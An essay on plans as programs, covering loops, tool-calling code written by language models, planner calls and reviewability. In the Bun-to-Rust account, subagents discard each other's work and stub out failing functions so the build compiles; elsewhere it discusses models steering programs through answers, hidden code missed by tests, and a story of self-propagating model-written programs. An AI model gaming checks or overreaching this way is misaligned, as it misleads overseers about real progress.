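A plan with T such readings has 2^T − 1 tests when written out as a full tree, or 1,048,575 when T is 20, while the code has one. *Tractability of Planning with Loops* gives compactness as one reason for putting loops in plans. Other reasons are that a planner often can't know how many times an action will need repeating, and that a plan with a loop applies to more situations.

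In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether this kind of compression would always be available. Marcel Schoppers, in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), proposed that a planner should work out a suitable reaction to every situation the robot might meet, whether or not the situation was part of the expected course of events. His robot stacked blocks in the presence of a mischievous baby who might interfere with them. A robot with a universal plan wouldn't need to replan after such an interruption, because it would look at the blocks again and do whatever the plan specified for that arrangement. (A universal plan covers every situation in one problem. Lin and Levesque's universal language has a program for every achievable goal.)

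Matthew Ginsberg replied in *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea* (1989) that the table of situations and reactions would in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. A clever encoding can't make most such tables much smaller. For example, twenty yes-or-no readings have 1,048,576 possible combinations. A rule that uses all twenty to choose between two actions has to assign an action to each combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 different rules. But there are fewer than 2^1,048,566 programs shorter than 1,048,566 bits, enough for less than one rule in a thousand. Almost all the rules therefore need a program of at least 131 kilobytes, which is nearly as long as the table itself.

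Ginsberg challenged the other side with the "fruitcake" problem, in which a robot must stack lettered blocks to spell that word. David Chapman responded with *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) and a program called Blockhead, which solved the problem without an enormous table. Schoppers defended his plans in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), treating them as stores of decisions a planner had already worked out.

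I think both sides were right, but about different kinds of rules. Ginsberg's calculation holds for a rule picked at random, but people want rules like "water when the soil is dry", which call for the same action in thousands of situations for the same reason. A short program can contain a complete policy when the problem has this kind of structure. Otherwise, the executor needs either a huge plan or a way to work out new answers during the run.

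Nils Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994) describes compact programs for controlling robots. Each program is an ordered list of conditions, each paired with an action, and the robot keeps doing the action for the first condition that currently holds. Robots that ran these programs built simple structures and then stayed idle as long as the structure met the goal. The programs were fairly easy to write but harder to debug, because a remaining error might cause no problems until someone used the program as part of a larger one.

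Short code can also behave in complicated ways. For example, someone could add a line to the sprinkler program to open the main valve if the twenty readings match one particular pattern. If the readings are random, a thousand test runs have about a 0.1% chance of hitting that pattern. A person reading the four or five lines will probably see the added line at once, but they might miss it in a program of several thousand lines.

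### Language models that write programs

Language models have made it easy to write plans in this form because they were trained on a lot of code. *Code as Policies* (Liang and colleagues, 2022) used a model to turn instructions in everyday language into Python programs for robots. The programs called functions that returned information from the camera and functions that moved the arm, so the robot's movements could depend on observations that the model never received. *ProgPrompt* (Singh and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar idea to household tasks. Its programs included checks, such as whether the robot was near an object before trying to pick it up, and a step to take if a check failed.

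In *Voyager* (Wang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote programs to play the video game Minecraft. It revised them in response to errors and what happened in the game, and stored the working ones in a library for reuse. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), by a different Wang and colleagues, introduced CodeAct, in which an agent takes every action by writing and running Python.

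Office work gives a simple example of such a plan. Suppose a model has to warn employees who have overspent on travel. Instead of looking up each person itself, it could write this:

```python
for person in get_team("sales"):               # 1
    spent = travel_expenses(person, "Q3")      # 2
    limit = travel_limit(person)               # 3
    if spent > limit:                          # 4
        send_email(person, f"You are over by {spent - limit}")  # 5
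```

- **Line 1** starts a loop whose length depends on the company's records. The model may not know who is on the team, or how many people there are.
- **Lines 2 and 3** call tools, and each value that comes back is an observation.
- **Line 4** is a branch. It makes the control flow (which step runs next) depend on those values.
- **Line 5** puts the values into the text of an email, so they also affect the data flow (what goes into a step's arguments).

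With a team of twenty, any of 1,048,576 sets of people might receive an email. If line 4 were deleted, everyone would receive one, but the plan would still be closed-loop because the emails would contain amounts that nobody knew when the model wrote the program. A reviewer who looked only for branches would not notice that the plan was closed-loop.

AI developers call this arrangement programmatic tool calling. In ordinary tool calling, the model requests one or more calls, reads the results and decides what to do next. In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that makes the calls and receives the results. The model sees only what the program prints or returns at the end.

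### One agent's run

*Building an Agent That Leverages Throwaway Code* (Ronacher, 2025) is a practitioner's account of agents that write short programs for tasks unrelated to software. Ronacher's agent runs Python in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach. In a sample run, the user asks it to find the current IP address and make a picture of it.

The agent writes three programs:

1. The first opens a file called `/network/current-ip`, reads the address and prints it.
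2. The second tries to draw the picture with a popular plotting library. It crashes, because the library looks for part of a web browser that the sandbox doesn't have.
3. The third reads the address again, draws the picture with a different library and saves it.

The run contains feedback at two levels. After the second program crashes, the model reads the error message and writes a third program in response. Within that third program, the code tries to load a set of fonts and falls back on the default one if that fails, without involving the model. The program inserts the address into the picture as data.

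The first program is also easy to misread. The sandbox has no network access of its own, and the code appears to open an ordinary file, but Ronacher set up the file system so that reading from that location makes a program outside the sandbox fetch the address over the network. A reviewer would have to know about this arrangement to realise that the line brings in fresh information from outside. Ronacher recommends the method because models have learned a lot about how files work, and because the outside program can control what they read and write.

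He also addresses the lamp-post problem with two limits. The system runs Python in a separate process, which it can interrupt if the code exceeds a time limit, and his sketch of the agent's main loop has a maximum number of steps. These limits ensure that the run ends, but not that it ends at a good point. For example, a program could run out of time after sending eleven of twenty emails, and stopping it wouldn't undo those eleven.

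### Does code work better than calling tools one at a time?

The CodeAct paper compared code with two other formats for requesting tools, structured data and plain text. It tested 17 language models on a new set of 82 tasks that each required several tools. Code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best model, a version of GPT-4, completed 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with text, the better of the two alternatives. With code, it also needed about two fewer turns on average.

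Anthropic published more recent figures in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). In its example, which is much like the one above, a model checks the travel expenses of twenty people. The model has to process more than 2,000 expense items if it uses ordinary tool calls, but a program can return only the results for the few people who are over budget. On complex research tasks, Anthropic found that programmatic tool calling reduced average use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information, and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. These accuracy gains are modest, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

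A model that calls tools one at a time is already closed-loop, because it sees each result before choosing the next step, so neither comparison tests feedback against no feedback. Code changes where the feedback goes. The program responds to most of the observations by a rule that the model wrote beforehand, which saves time and avoids copying errors, but the model loses the chance to notice something the rule didn't anticipate. If one of the 2,000 expense items is obviously a typing error, a model that reads them all might spot it, whereas the program will add it to the total.

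*ProgPrompt* comes closer to testing feedback itself. Singh and colleagues ran their system with and without the checks in the generated programs. Without the checks, the robot could carry out a clearly smaller share of the steps the model had written, though the number of tasks it completed fell by less. This is what one would expect if the checks mainly catch missing preconditions, such as being near an object before picking it up. In the tree-chopping example, by comparison, feedback raises the chance of success from 10% to 100%.

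### One program for a whole family of problems

A model can also write a single program for many problems. In *Prompt, Prove, Patch* (2026), by Dominik Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, a language model writes policies for whole classes of planning problems, such as delivering any number of packages between any number of cities. The policies consist of rules about general features of a situation, such as how many packages are still in the wrong city, and can't mention particular objects. A rule can require a step to reduce such a number.

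A loop that runs until no work is left must end if the amount of unfinished work is a count that starts at a finite number and falls with every step. For example, every successful chop reduces the remaining thickness of a wooden trunk, but chopping at a lamp post leaves its thickness unchanged.

A separate verifier then checks the policy on a set of training problems. The policy may allow several next steps in the same situation, so the verifier follows all of them to check that the policy works whichever is chosen. If the policy fails, the verifier returns either a situation in which the policy allows no step or a cycle that could repeat forever. The model uses this to revise the policy. *Planning with Loops* (Levesque, 2005) had already separated generating such plans from verifying them, though not with a language model.

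The method produced a verified policy in 14 of 15 planning domains. Drexler and colleagues attribute the failure in the other domain to a limit on which features the policy language can express. The verifier can find endless cycles because each training problem has a finite, fully specified set of situations, unlike an office or a lawn. The proofs cover only the training problems. The researchers also ran the policies on new problems in the same 14 domains, and the policies reached the goal every time.

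## Plans that call a planner or language model while they run

A homeowner who is away for a month could leave the sprinkler with this program:

```python
for morning in range(30):
    reading = soil_sensor()
    minutes = ask_model(f"Soil moisture is {reading}. Water for how long?")
    water(minutes)
```

Like the sprinkler programs in the previous section, this one is closed-loop. A person who reads "if the soil is dry, water for twenty minutes" knows what will happen on a dry morning, but can't tell from reading this program because its third line is a planner call. A planner call is a step that gets a decision, a value or a new plan from a planner or language model while the plan is running.

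A closed-loop plan can therefore fix every response in advance or leave some decisions until it runs. Both are policies in the mathematical sense. If the model always gave the same answer to the same question, every reading would have a fixed number of minutes, as under the written rule, though nobody has worked those numbers out. In practice, a language model's output is usually partly random, and the company that hosts the model may replace it halfway through the month, so it is safer to count each reply as an observation.

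### A plan that needs no further planning

De Giacomo and colleagues hold that a planner should produce a description of behaviour that does "not itself require deliberation to interpret". Otherwise, they point out, working out how to execute a plan could be as hard as achieving the original goal. For example, the plan "While you don't know that the goal holds, choose an action and do it" still requires deliberation to choose each action.

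They formalize the condition using the epistemically feasible program from the section on branches. The executor of such a program always knows either that the program has finished or which single step comes next.

An epistemically feasible program doesn't have to end. For example, it can repeat "check the soil every morning and water if it is dry" forever. But if the executor's knowledge guarantees that an epistemically feasible program can reach its end, every run does reach it, whatever the sensor readings are. The definition also allows programs of any form, so unlike tree programs, it covers loops and sensors with infinitely many possible values.

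The month-long sprinkler program passes this test if `ask_model` counts as a sensor. The executor always has a definite next step, because it sends the question and then waters for the number of minutes the model returns. This question of what counts doesn't arise for De Giacomo and colleagues, whose primitive actions are ones a robot performs in its surroundings, such as moving and sensing. For a program that calls a language model, whoever applies the test must first decide whether the call is a primitive action. If it is, passing the test shows that the executor won't get stuck, but the model may still be making decisions while the program runs.

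### IndiGolog's search operator

Researchers were putting planning inside running programs long before language models. De Giacomo and Levesque (1999), in *An Incremental Interpreter for High-Level Programs with Sensing*, introduced a way to do this in the robot language IndiGolog. Suppose a robot's program is "take the left corridor or the right one, make the day's deliveries, and finish at the charger". An off-line interpreter has to work out the whole day's actions before the robot moves, because either corridor might make the last step impossible, while an on-line interpreter picks a corridor at random and sends the robot down it.

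The search operator lets the programmer choose something in between by marking the part of the program that needs thought. For example:

*Search { take the left corridor or the right one; check that you can reach the lift }; make the deliveries; check that you are at the charger.*

The robot looks ahead only as far as the lift, takes a corridor that leads there, and then carries on without looking ahead. If it isn't at the charger at the end of the day, the program fails, since the robot can't go back and take the other corridor. De Giacomo and Levesque let the programmer decide how cautious to be.

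They delayed some of the planning to reduce the amount of search. Off-line search has to find a way to finish for both results of every yes-or-no sensing action, so a block with twenty of them may require more than a million cases. If the robot senses first and searches afterwards, it only has to consider the results it got. Loops make the difference larger, because the number of times they will run isn't known in advance.

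The 1999 operator checked that some way to finish existed in every case, but not that the executor would know which one it was. It would therefore permit the action *a* in the four-action example from the section on branches, where the executor gets stuck because it can't tell whether *b* or *c* comes next. The operator that De Giacomo and colleagues proposed in 2002 must find an epistemically feasible program for the whole block before taking the first step, and the executor then follows that program without further planning. They prove that the block will finish whatever the sensors report, as long as nothing outside the program interferes.

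The code inside a search block limits what the planner may choose, which in the example is one of two corridors. A call to a language model has no such limit unless the programmer adds one. Unlike a language model's reply, the planner's choice also comes with a proof, based on what the robot knows, that the block can be completed.

### What a call may return

How much a planner call leaves open depends mostly on what the program will accept as a reply.

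| The call returns | Example | What a reviewer can know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| one label from a fixed list | "refund", "repair" or "information" | every path the program can take |
| a value for an argument | the text of an email | which steps run, but not their content |
| the next step | one of ten tools, up to fifteen times | the available tools and the maximum number of steps |
| new code | a program that the executor then runs | the limits on what running code can reach |

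Suppose a shop's program calls a language model four times to handle each customer email. It asks what the customer wants (a refund, a repair or information), what the product is (a phone, a laptop or an accessory), how urgent the matter is (today, this week or later) and which language to answer in (English, French or German). After each reply, the program runs one of three short routines, so there are at most 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 paths. The programmer wrote only twelve routines, and a reviewer can read them all and print out the 81 combinations.

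The model might also reply with something that isn't on the list. If the program stops when that happens, there is 1 path that ends this way at the first call, 3 at the second, 9 at the third and 27 at the fourth. That adds 40 paths, for a total of 121.

The model may choose badly, and a customer may write an email designed to make it do so, but the plan will still follow one of the paths written into it. A reviewer can therefore check whether any path is unacceptable without estimating how likely the model is to choose it. Some security designs restrict models that read untrusted text to a fixed set of replies.

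Suppose the fourth call returns code instead of a language. There are 27 ways to reach that step, but no useful list of what can happen after it. If the reply can have up to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^5000 possible texts. Listing them wouldn't help much, because the reviewer would still have to work out what each program does, and some programs would contain further calls.

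When a call returns a value, the call's effect depends largely on how the program uses that value. If the sprinkler program accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 30, the model has 31 possible replies each morning, so it is in effect choosing from a list of labels. An email's wording can vary without limit, but it matters less than the recipient's address or the size of a refund. If the program passes the value to the operating system as a command, the model is in effect returning code.

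When a program calls a language model in a loop, the labels the model returns can determine which step runs next. Suppose the model picks which of three stages to run next, fifteen times in a row. Each reply is just a label, but there are 14,348,907 possible orders. A reviewer can no longer tell from reading the three routines whether "send" might run before "check". The programmer can rule that out with a line of code that blocks sending anything unchecked.

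The table also leaves out what happens before the reply arrives. A plain model call only returns text, but an agent with its own tools may edit files or send messages before it returns "done". A reviewer therefore needs to know which tools an agent can use as well as what it can return.

### Model queries inside a plan

*AdaPlanner* (2023) is an early system that combined several of these kinds of call. A language model wrote a Python program for a household task in a text-based simulation, and the program could query the model again during the run. The simulation described the world in sentences, such as one listing a knife, a lettuce, a saltshaker and a soap bottle on a countertop. When queried, the model could pick the useful item out of such a sentence and return it as a value for the next line of the program to use.

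When an observation contradicted the program's assumptions, the model wrote a revised program. In one example, the first plan left out going to a sink before cleaning a lettuce, and the revised plan added that step. AdaPlanner calls such observations out-of-plan feedback. In-plan feedback leaves the code unchanged, so only out-of-plan feedback can add a step that wasn't in the plan somebody reviewed.

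### Leaving the path to the programmer

Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, turn a human expert's procedure into a program, called a blueprint, before any task arrives. The program calls a language model for limited jobs, such as summarising an error log or picking a restaurant from a list that the code has already filtered, but "never to decide the workflow's path". A model may help draft the blueprint, which people then correct and approve. The blueprints measured in the paper are 87 to 332 lines long.

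Qiu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, describe a blueprint used there to diagnose servers that have run out of memory. It calls the model twice per incident, once to explain the cause and once to suggest a remedy, and a person reviews the draft before anyone acts on it. The diagnosis includes a snapshot of the server's memory. Taking the snapshot briefly freezes the machine, so the code allows it only after the server has stopped handling users' requests. The researchers report that about six incidents per quarter had involved a snapshot of a server still in use, and that none did after they added this check. These are a company's own before-and-after figures, but the explanation is simple, because the model cannot choose when the snapshot is taken.

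They also tested the method on TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips that obey many rules. With Claude Sonnet 4, the blueprint system satisfied every rule in 35.56% of tasks, compared with 18% for ATLAS, a group of cooperating agents. The gap might exist because a blueprint's programmer has to know the rules, so the researchers also wrote the rules into the other systems' prompts. On 100 tasks, ATLAS then scored 24.5 and the blueprint system 37.2.

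These figures are hard to rely on because they are inconsistent. The paper reports 11 violations of common-sense rules in 1,000 tasks, but also reports that about 46% of the plans broke at least one such rule. It describes the 100-task scores as the average of two rates, but in the main results those two rates average about 71 for the blueprint system. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though its direction is plausible, since code that removes visited restaurants from the list makes it impossible to visit one twice.

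Code enforces only the rules that somebody wrote into it. The blueprint system violated users' requirements, such as a budget, 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS. Qiu and colleagues say their blueprint focused on the unstated rules and that more checks would close this gap. On a benchmark of simulated science experiments, their system and an ordinary agent both failed at tasks such as growing plants and working out patterns of inheritance, which require discoveries that a fixed procedure can't anticipate. They recommend ordinary agents for open-ended problems.

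### When the model's answers shape the program's path

In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also want code to control the order of events. They argue that a loop in a program runs exactly as many times as its code specifies, whereas a model that decides each step as it goes may repeat an item, skip one or stop early. If a model gets each decision right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it makes fifty correct decisions in a row only about 61% of the time. A model that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better, but it would still be less reliable than the loop.

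They say that a model inside their system "cannot alter the program's execution path". This is true in the sense that the model can't skip a line of code or leave a loop early unless the code allows it. But the model's answers can still determine which of the paths in the code the program follows. The program may query the model for the next stage and branch on the answer, or run a loop in which the code limits the number of steps and the model decides what to do in each. A function triggered by the model's judgment may also make further model calls, so the full set of calls is determined only during the run.

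Another feature does let the model change the code. When a function starts failing its tests, the system asks a model for a replacement and adopts it if it passes every test. The replacement then runs like any other code. The tests limit what it can do in the situations they cover but, as with the hidden valve command in the previous section, they may not reveal what it does in a rare situation.

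Qi and colleagues built an agent on this plan that operates a computer through its screen, and tested it on three parts of the OSWorld benchmark:

| Part of OSWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | Same model with LLM-as-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 78.5% | 93.5% |
| several applications together | 60.2% | 80.0% |
| operating system | 91.7% | 100% |

Their agent had at most 15 steps per task, while the model alone had 100. The researchers took the results for the model alone from a public leaderboard instead of running both systems under the same conditions. They also didn't test their agent with parts removed, so the gain could come from its prompts or tools rather than from what controls the loop.

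Their headline comparison, 86.8% overall against 80.4% for the best earlier system, is weaker evidence because no single weighting of the three parts produces both their agent's 86.8% and the overall scores they list for some other systems. The other systems' overall scores probably cover the whole benchmark.

### Calls that start another programmer

Some systems let a model write a program that calls a model to write another program. In *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), a model works in an interactive Python session, writing a line or two at a time and getting the result before it continues. When it calls a subtask, a new session opens, and the model writes code there until it returns an answer to the first session. In the paper's experiments, these nested sessions were crucial for solving the tasks.

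*Recursive Language Models* (2025) applies a similar arrangement to inputs that may be too long for a model to read in one go. The input sits in a Python session as a variable, and the model writes code to look through it. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one version. They offer the model two functions, among others:

- `llm_query` sends a question to a language model and returns its answer.
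- `rlm_query` starts another recursive language model on the question.

The calling program passes a question to either function and gets back an answer, but the second function may write and run any number of programs first. A reviewer who sees only that an answer came back can't tell how much happened in between.

The main model is also instructed to run one block of code per turn, look at the output and continue. It therefore decides what code to run at each turn, so nobody can review a complete program at the start. That version limits the nesting to one level and cuts off the output of each block at 20,000 characters. A limit on nesting, like a cap on a loop, restricts how many calls can run. If every program could make ten calls and the nesting could go three levels deep, the total could reach 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 calls.

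How much it matters that nobody reviews the code depends on what the code can access. A recursive language model that can only read a long document and report on it may write thousands of unreviewed programs and do no harm beyond giving a wrong answer.

### Sixty-four agents translating Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger example. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Sumner translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, using about 50 "dynamic workflows" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. At the peak, 64 copies of the model ran at once.

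According to Anthropic's documentation, a dynamic workflow is a JavaScript program that Claude writes for the task. The program contains the loops and branches. Each call to the `agent()` function starts a subagent, another instance of the model with its own instructions and tools. The program can require the subagent's reply to fit a particular format, and the call fails if the reply still doesn't fit after five attempts.

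Sumner translated the files with a loop that used four subagents per file. One wrote the Rust version, two looked for mistakes, and one made the corrections. A reader could have worked out from the program beforehand that 1,448 files would take 5,792 calls, but not what Rust code the subagents would write.

Claude Code blocks the script from reading the clock or generating random numbers, so that a restarted run makes the same calls in the same order. It reuses the saved replies for as long as the calls match. The script and the replies so far always determine the next call. If the replies count as sensor readings, the script is therefore epistemically feasible, and the subagents make all the open decisions.

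About two minutes into the full translation, subagents began to disrupt each other's work by running commands that set aside or discarded changes in the shared files. The loop was working as written, but the subagents had access to those commands. Sumner had Claude edit the workflow to forbid them, but this was only a prompt instruction, not a technical barrier. Later, some of Bun's tests risked overwhelming the machine. Sumner wrote that this "needed stronger isolation than 'please'" and used the operating system to limit memory and processor use, though the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

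When Sumner asked for code that would compile, the subagents replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. The compiler, a reliable sensor, correctly reported fewer errors, but the translation had not improved. Sumner responded by giving the reviewing subagents a stricter rule about workarounds.

Sumner watched the workflows for most of the eleven days and had Claude change the loops that controlled the subagents when he found a fault. Claude Code can show a person the script before a run begins, although it skips this step in some modes. Approving the script doesn't cover later edits.

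By the end, all of Bun's tests, which include more than a million individual checks, passed on every platform. (Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* had earlier reported a 99.8% pass rate.) The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. The team later found and fixed 19 bugs that the translation had introduced. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model, and few projects have tests this thorough. His account is good evidence that such a plan can complete a very large job, but with no comparison group it doesn't show how much the workflows contributed.

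### Is the model a sensor or a planner?

The shop's program could ask a model "Does this email say that the product is broken?", which uses the model as a sensor, or "Should we give this customer a refund?", which uses it as a planner. Judged only by the number of paths, the two questions are equally safe, because each has two possible answers and both lead to the same two branches.

The first question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the shop wants, so someone can label 200 emails by hand and compare those labels with the model's answers. If the model gets all 200 right, its true error rate is probably below about 1.5%, provided that future emails resemble the sample. Emails written to fool the model won't. To test the refund question in the same way, the shop would first have to decide which refunds are right, which is the decision it was handing to the model.

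When the model answers "Which stage next?" in *LLM-as-Code*, it is planning, although its answer has the form of a sensor reading. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) includes a pattern in which a model classifies the task and the program then chooses a route. The model is close to being a sensor if the categories describe the task, as "bug report" does, but it is choosing what to do if the categories are the routes themselves.

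How much the model knows about the plan also affects whether it can steer the program. A model given only an email and a question about it has little basis for choosing its answer according to what will happen next. Qiu and colleagues give each call a narrow prompt, mainly to save tokens and keep the model on its task. Qi and colleagues give each call the full context of the calls that led to it. This may produce better answers, but the model can then work out what each answer will lead to and could steer the program through its answer to a factual question. Even with a narrow prompt, the model can sometimes infer the consequences from the question itself. For example, a model asked whether two files are duplicates can guess that one of them may be deleted.

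Whether a model works as a planner or a sensor depends on how the program uses its output, not on whether it plans internally. A program could use a route planner only to check whether any route gets a parcel to Leeds by noon, and show the customer yes or no. The route planner then works as a sensor, even though it has to do a lot of planning to answer. If the program sends a van along the route that the route planner returns, the same software works as the planner.

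A programmer can often replace a question for a planner with questions for a sensor. Instead of asking the model "Should we give a refund?", the program could ask it whether the email says the product is broken, look up the date and price in the shop's records, and apply a written rule, such as refunding broken products under $200 within thirty days. A reviewer can read the rule and test the model's answers to the one remaining question. The shop loses the model's judgment in cases the rule wasn't written for, such as a customer who was in hospital on day thirty. It could send those cases to a person, as long as the program can identify them.

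## Whether executing a program-like plan differs from acting

Suppose the shop from the previous section gets its refund program from an AI planner that has no access to the shop's bank account. The owner installs the program, and the next morning it refunds a customer $80. Nobody at the shop read the customer's email, and the planner had decided a week earlier which emails would lead to refunds. This gives some reason to say that the planner paid the customer, even though it only wrote the code.

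The argument for saying so has three premises:

1. A program that maps observations to actions is a policy.
2. An agent's conduct is the running of a policy.
3. If the program runs as written, nobody decides anything between the planner's output and its effects.

So a planner that outputs such a program acts through it. If that is right, the planner isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense, even if it only reports the program and doesn't run it.

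The first premise is true by definition, but it establishes little. A fixed list of actions is also a policy, and when a timer runs the list, nobody has anything left to decide. So if the argument works, an AI that writes a watering schedule acts through the timer. Anyone who accepts the conclusion for programs but considers a schedule mere advice needs a further reason to treat them differently.

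### A chess table that never searches

The second premise is true if it means only that a policy can describe any agent's behaviour. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history of observations, so it already includes the effects of whatever the agent would have learned by then. This holds even for an agent that searches for a new answer each time, learns from its mistakes or revises its aims.

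If the premise means that being an agent is nothing more than running a policy, it is false. A chess endgame table shows why. It lists the best move in every position with a particular few pieces left. With a king and rook against a lone king, the three pieces can be arranged in 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways, not all of them legal. To make the table, a program starts from the checkmate positions and works backwards. It marks the positions in which White can give mate at once, then those in which every Black move leads to one of these, and so on until it finds no more. White can then win by looking up each move, and never needs more than sixteen moves.

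A machine that plays from the table has a reply to every move the opponent makes, but it doesn't search or learn as it plays. The search ended when the table was complete. Another machine that searches on every turn could play exactly the same moves, and a spectator couldn't tell the two apart.

The table and the searching machine differ when something happens that the table doesn't cover. If the players agree halfway through a game that rooks may move at most three squares, the table still has only the moves for the old rules, but the searching machine can work out new ones once somebody tells it the new rule.

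In *Planning Agents*, Pollock reports a common view that only agents that learn are real rational agents, because the others merely run a program their makers gave them. He considers this a red herring. For safety, too, the label matters less than what the machine does in situations nobody anticipated. The refund program may handle every email the planner anticipated just as a clerk would, yet respond very differently from the clerk to an email the planner didn't anticipate.

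### Who decides after the planner has finished?

The third premise leaves out the person who starts the program. *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth*, an essay in the form of a story, describes someone who asks a text-only language model how to get a lot of paperclips. The model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for more creative ideas, it replies with a short program that would call the model again and turn its ideas into further programs. The user reads the code, sees that it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders, and doesn't run it. The story then describes what would have happened if the user had run it, starting with a few clumsy scripts and ending with a swarm of programs that nobody controls.

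If the user declines to install the code, the model's output has no effects, so the user clearly made a decision. How much this protects anyone depends on how well users understand the code and how often they refuse it. If a shop owner has pressed "install" two hundred times without reading anything, the third premise is close to true of that shop.

People can also stop a program after it has started, if they are fast enough. Suppose a program sends ten emails a second, and its owner needs thirty seconds to notice a mistake and stop the program. By then, 300 emails have gone out. A one-minute pause after the first five emails would give the owner time to stop the program before it sends any more. The pause makes the premise less true without adding a branch or a sensor.

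Programs that contain planner calls don't fit the premise, because the model makes decisions between the planner's output and the effects. Oddly, the argument covers these programs least well, even though they are the most like agents. Counting the model as part of what acts could repair the argument, but then the planner would no longer be the only one acting.

Developers can overlook this as well. tianpan.co's *The LLM-as-Compiler Pattern* (2026) recommends having a model write the whole plan before anything runs, and promises auditors a fixed document "specifying every decision before execution". But it also assigns some of the plan's operations to a language model, whose answers the document can't specify. An auditor who asks why the system approved a payment may find only that the model's output was "yes".

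### Executors that don't run a plan as written

The premise also depends on the executor following the plan mechanically. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) trace this assumption through AI research and contrast two views of how plans are used. On the first view, plans are programs, and "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb." The executor performs each step, checks the conditions it was told to check, and returns control to the planner when it gets into trouble. On the second, plans are communication, and a plan is more like a friend's directions, which people use as one resource among others while they keep deciding again what to do.

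Their example is the route from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, three blocks away. Three people who didn't know the area found the station with a single sentence of directions. The sentence left out a fence they had to go around and an avenue they had to cross, and it told them to cross Essex Street, which had no sign near that corner. Anyone who gives the instruction to walk to the end of the street also assumes, as Agre and Chapman put it, that you "have the sense to disobey it" when the street is full of slush or dangerous-looking people.

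They found the same thing in videotapes of people playing cooperative arcade games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other often did something else first, and neither player regarded this as disobedience. For example, the second player might first turn right to kill a monster that would otherwise have shot her in the back.

A plan has to spell out far more when its executor is dumb. Agre and Chapman argue that this makes such plans impractical to write, that unexpected events disrupt them, and that somebody still has to connect the words in the plan to the objects in front of the executor. The step "put block A on block B" is easy if every block has a bar code, but identifying the right car in a car park can take real knowledge.

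Instructions for AI programming agents now often look like directions. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* sets out rules for plans that a coding agent will follow for hours. A plan must start with the purpose of the work, define its terms in plain language and contain everything that someone completely new to the code would need. The agent can read files and run tests, but it doesn't know what was said in earlier conversations. The plan therefore has to supply that context, but it relies on the agent's considerable intelligence.

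An executor like this makes many decisions between the planner's output and its effects. If the executor is a person, that can be a safeguard, because a person who understands the purpose of a step can refuse to take it. If the executor is another AI agent, the decisions have moved to that agent, and reviewers can learn little from the plan about how it will make them. The agent may execute even a numbered list in a closed loop.

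### Four things that "acting" combines

The word "agent" usually covers several abilities at once. In the lecture slides *Practical reasoning agents*, Williams defines an intelligent agent as a computer system capable of flexible autonomous action, where "flexible" means reactive, pro-active and social. Dividing acting into four parts makes it easier to compare with running a plan.

Georgeff and Lansky (1987) used the example of a drive to the airport to show that people get much of the information they need, such as which lane to get into and when to slow down, while they are driving.

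- **Responding to observations** is braking when the light turns red. The driver can adopt the rule before leaving home.
- **Searching during execution** is working out a new route at the roadside.
- **Adapting to events the planner didn't foresee** is coping with a cow in the tunnel.
- **Controlling the effectors** is having your hands on the wheel. An effector is whatever a system uses to change the world, such as a valve, a robot arm or access to an email account.

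Controlling a device, responding to new information and searching for plans during execution can occur separately. A navigation app with live traffic data responds to the car's position and searches for new routes throughout the trip, but it doesn't steer the car. A sprinkler timer controls a valve without responding to new information or searching for plans.

| Plan | Responds to observations | Searches during execution | Adapts to unforeseen events | Controls the effectors |
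|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight-line plan | no | no | no | depends on the executor |
| tree program | yes, a limited number of times | no | only if they cause a reading that the tree tests for | depends on the executor |
| loop | yes, as long as it runs | only if the code contains a search procedure | like a tree, and it can redo work that something has undone | depends on the executor |
| plan with planner calls | yes | usually, inside the calls | yes, as far as the permitted replies allow | depends on the executor |

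The third ability is a matter of degree. If a neighbour's pipe bursts and floods the lawn, the sensor reads "wet" and the program correctly skips the watering. The planner never thought of burst pipes, but it did plan for a wet reading. The program would get it wrong if the pipe had leaked bleach, because the sensor doesn't measure that.

Unforeseen events can also be lucky ones. Agre and Chapman imagine someone going to the kitchen to fetch a pen. A check before the next step will detect a problem such as a closed kitchen door. But a plan that checks only for problems won't detect an opportunity, such as a pen on a desk just outside the kitchen, because passing it by doesn't make any step fail.

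A loop in a plan can contain a search because code can express anything a computer can do. A planner could write a chess engine into its plan, and the plan would search on every turn without calling the planner again. Even a simple loop such as "try each key until the door opens" searches by trial and error, and it finds the right key without any reasoning about locks.

The last column is the same in every row because control of the effectors doesn't depend on the plan's form. A refund program printed on a page has no effect on a bank account, but a straight-line list of steps does if a machine with the password carries it out. The argument that running code is acting is right about the first column, since a branching program responds to the world as an agent does. That doesn't show that the program has the other three abilities, or that the planner has them through it.

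### Where planning stops and acting starts in a robot

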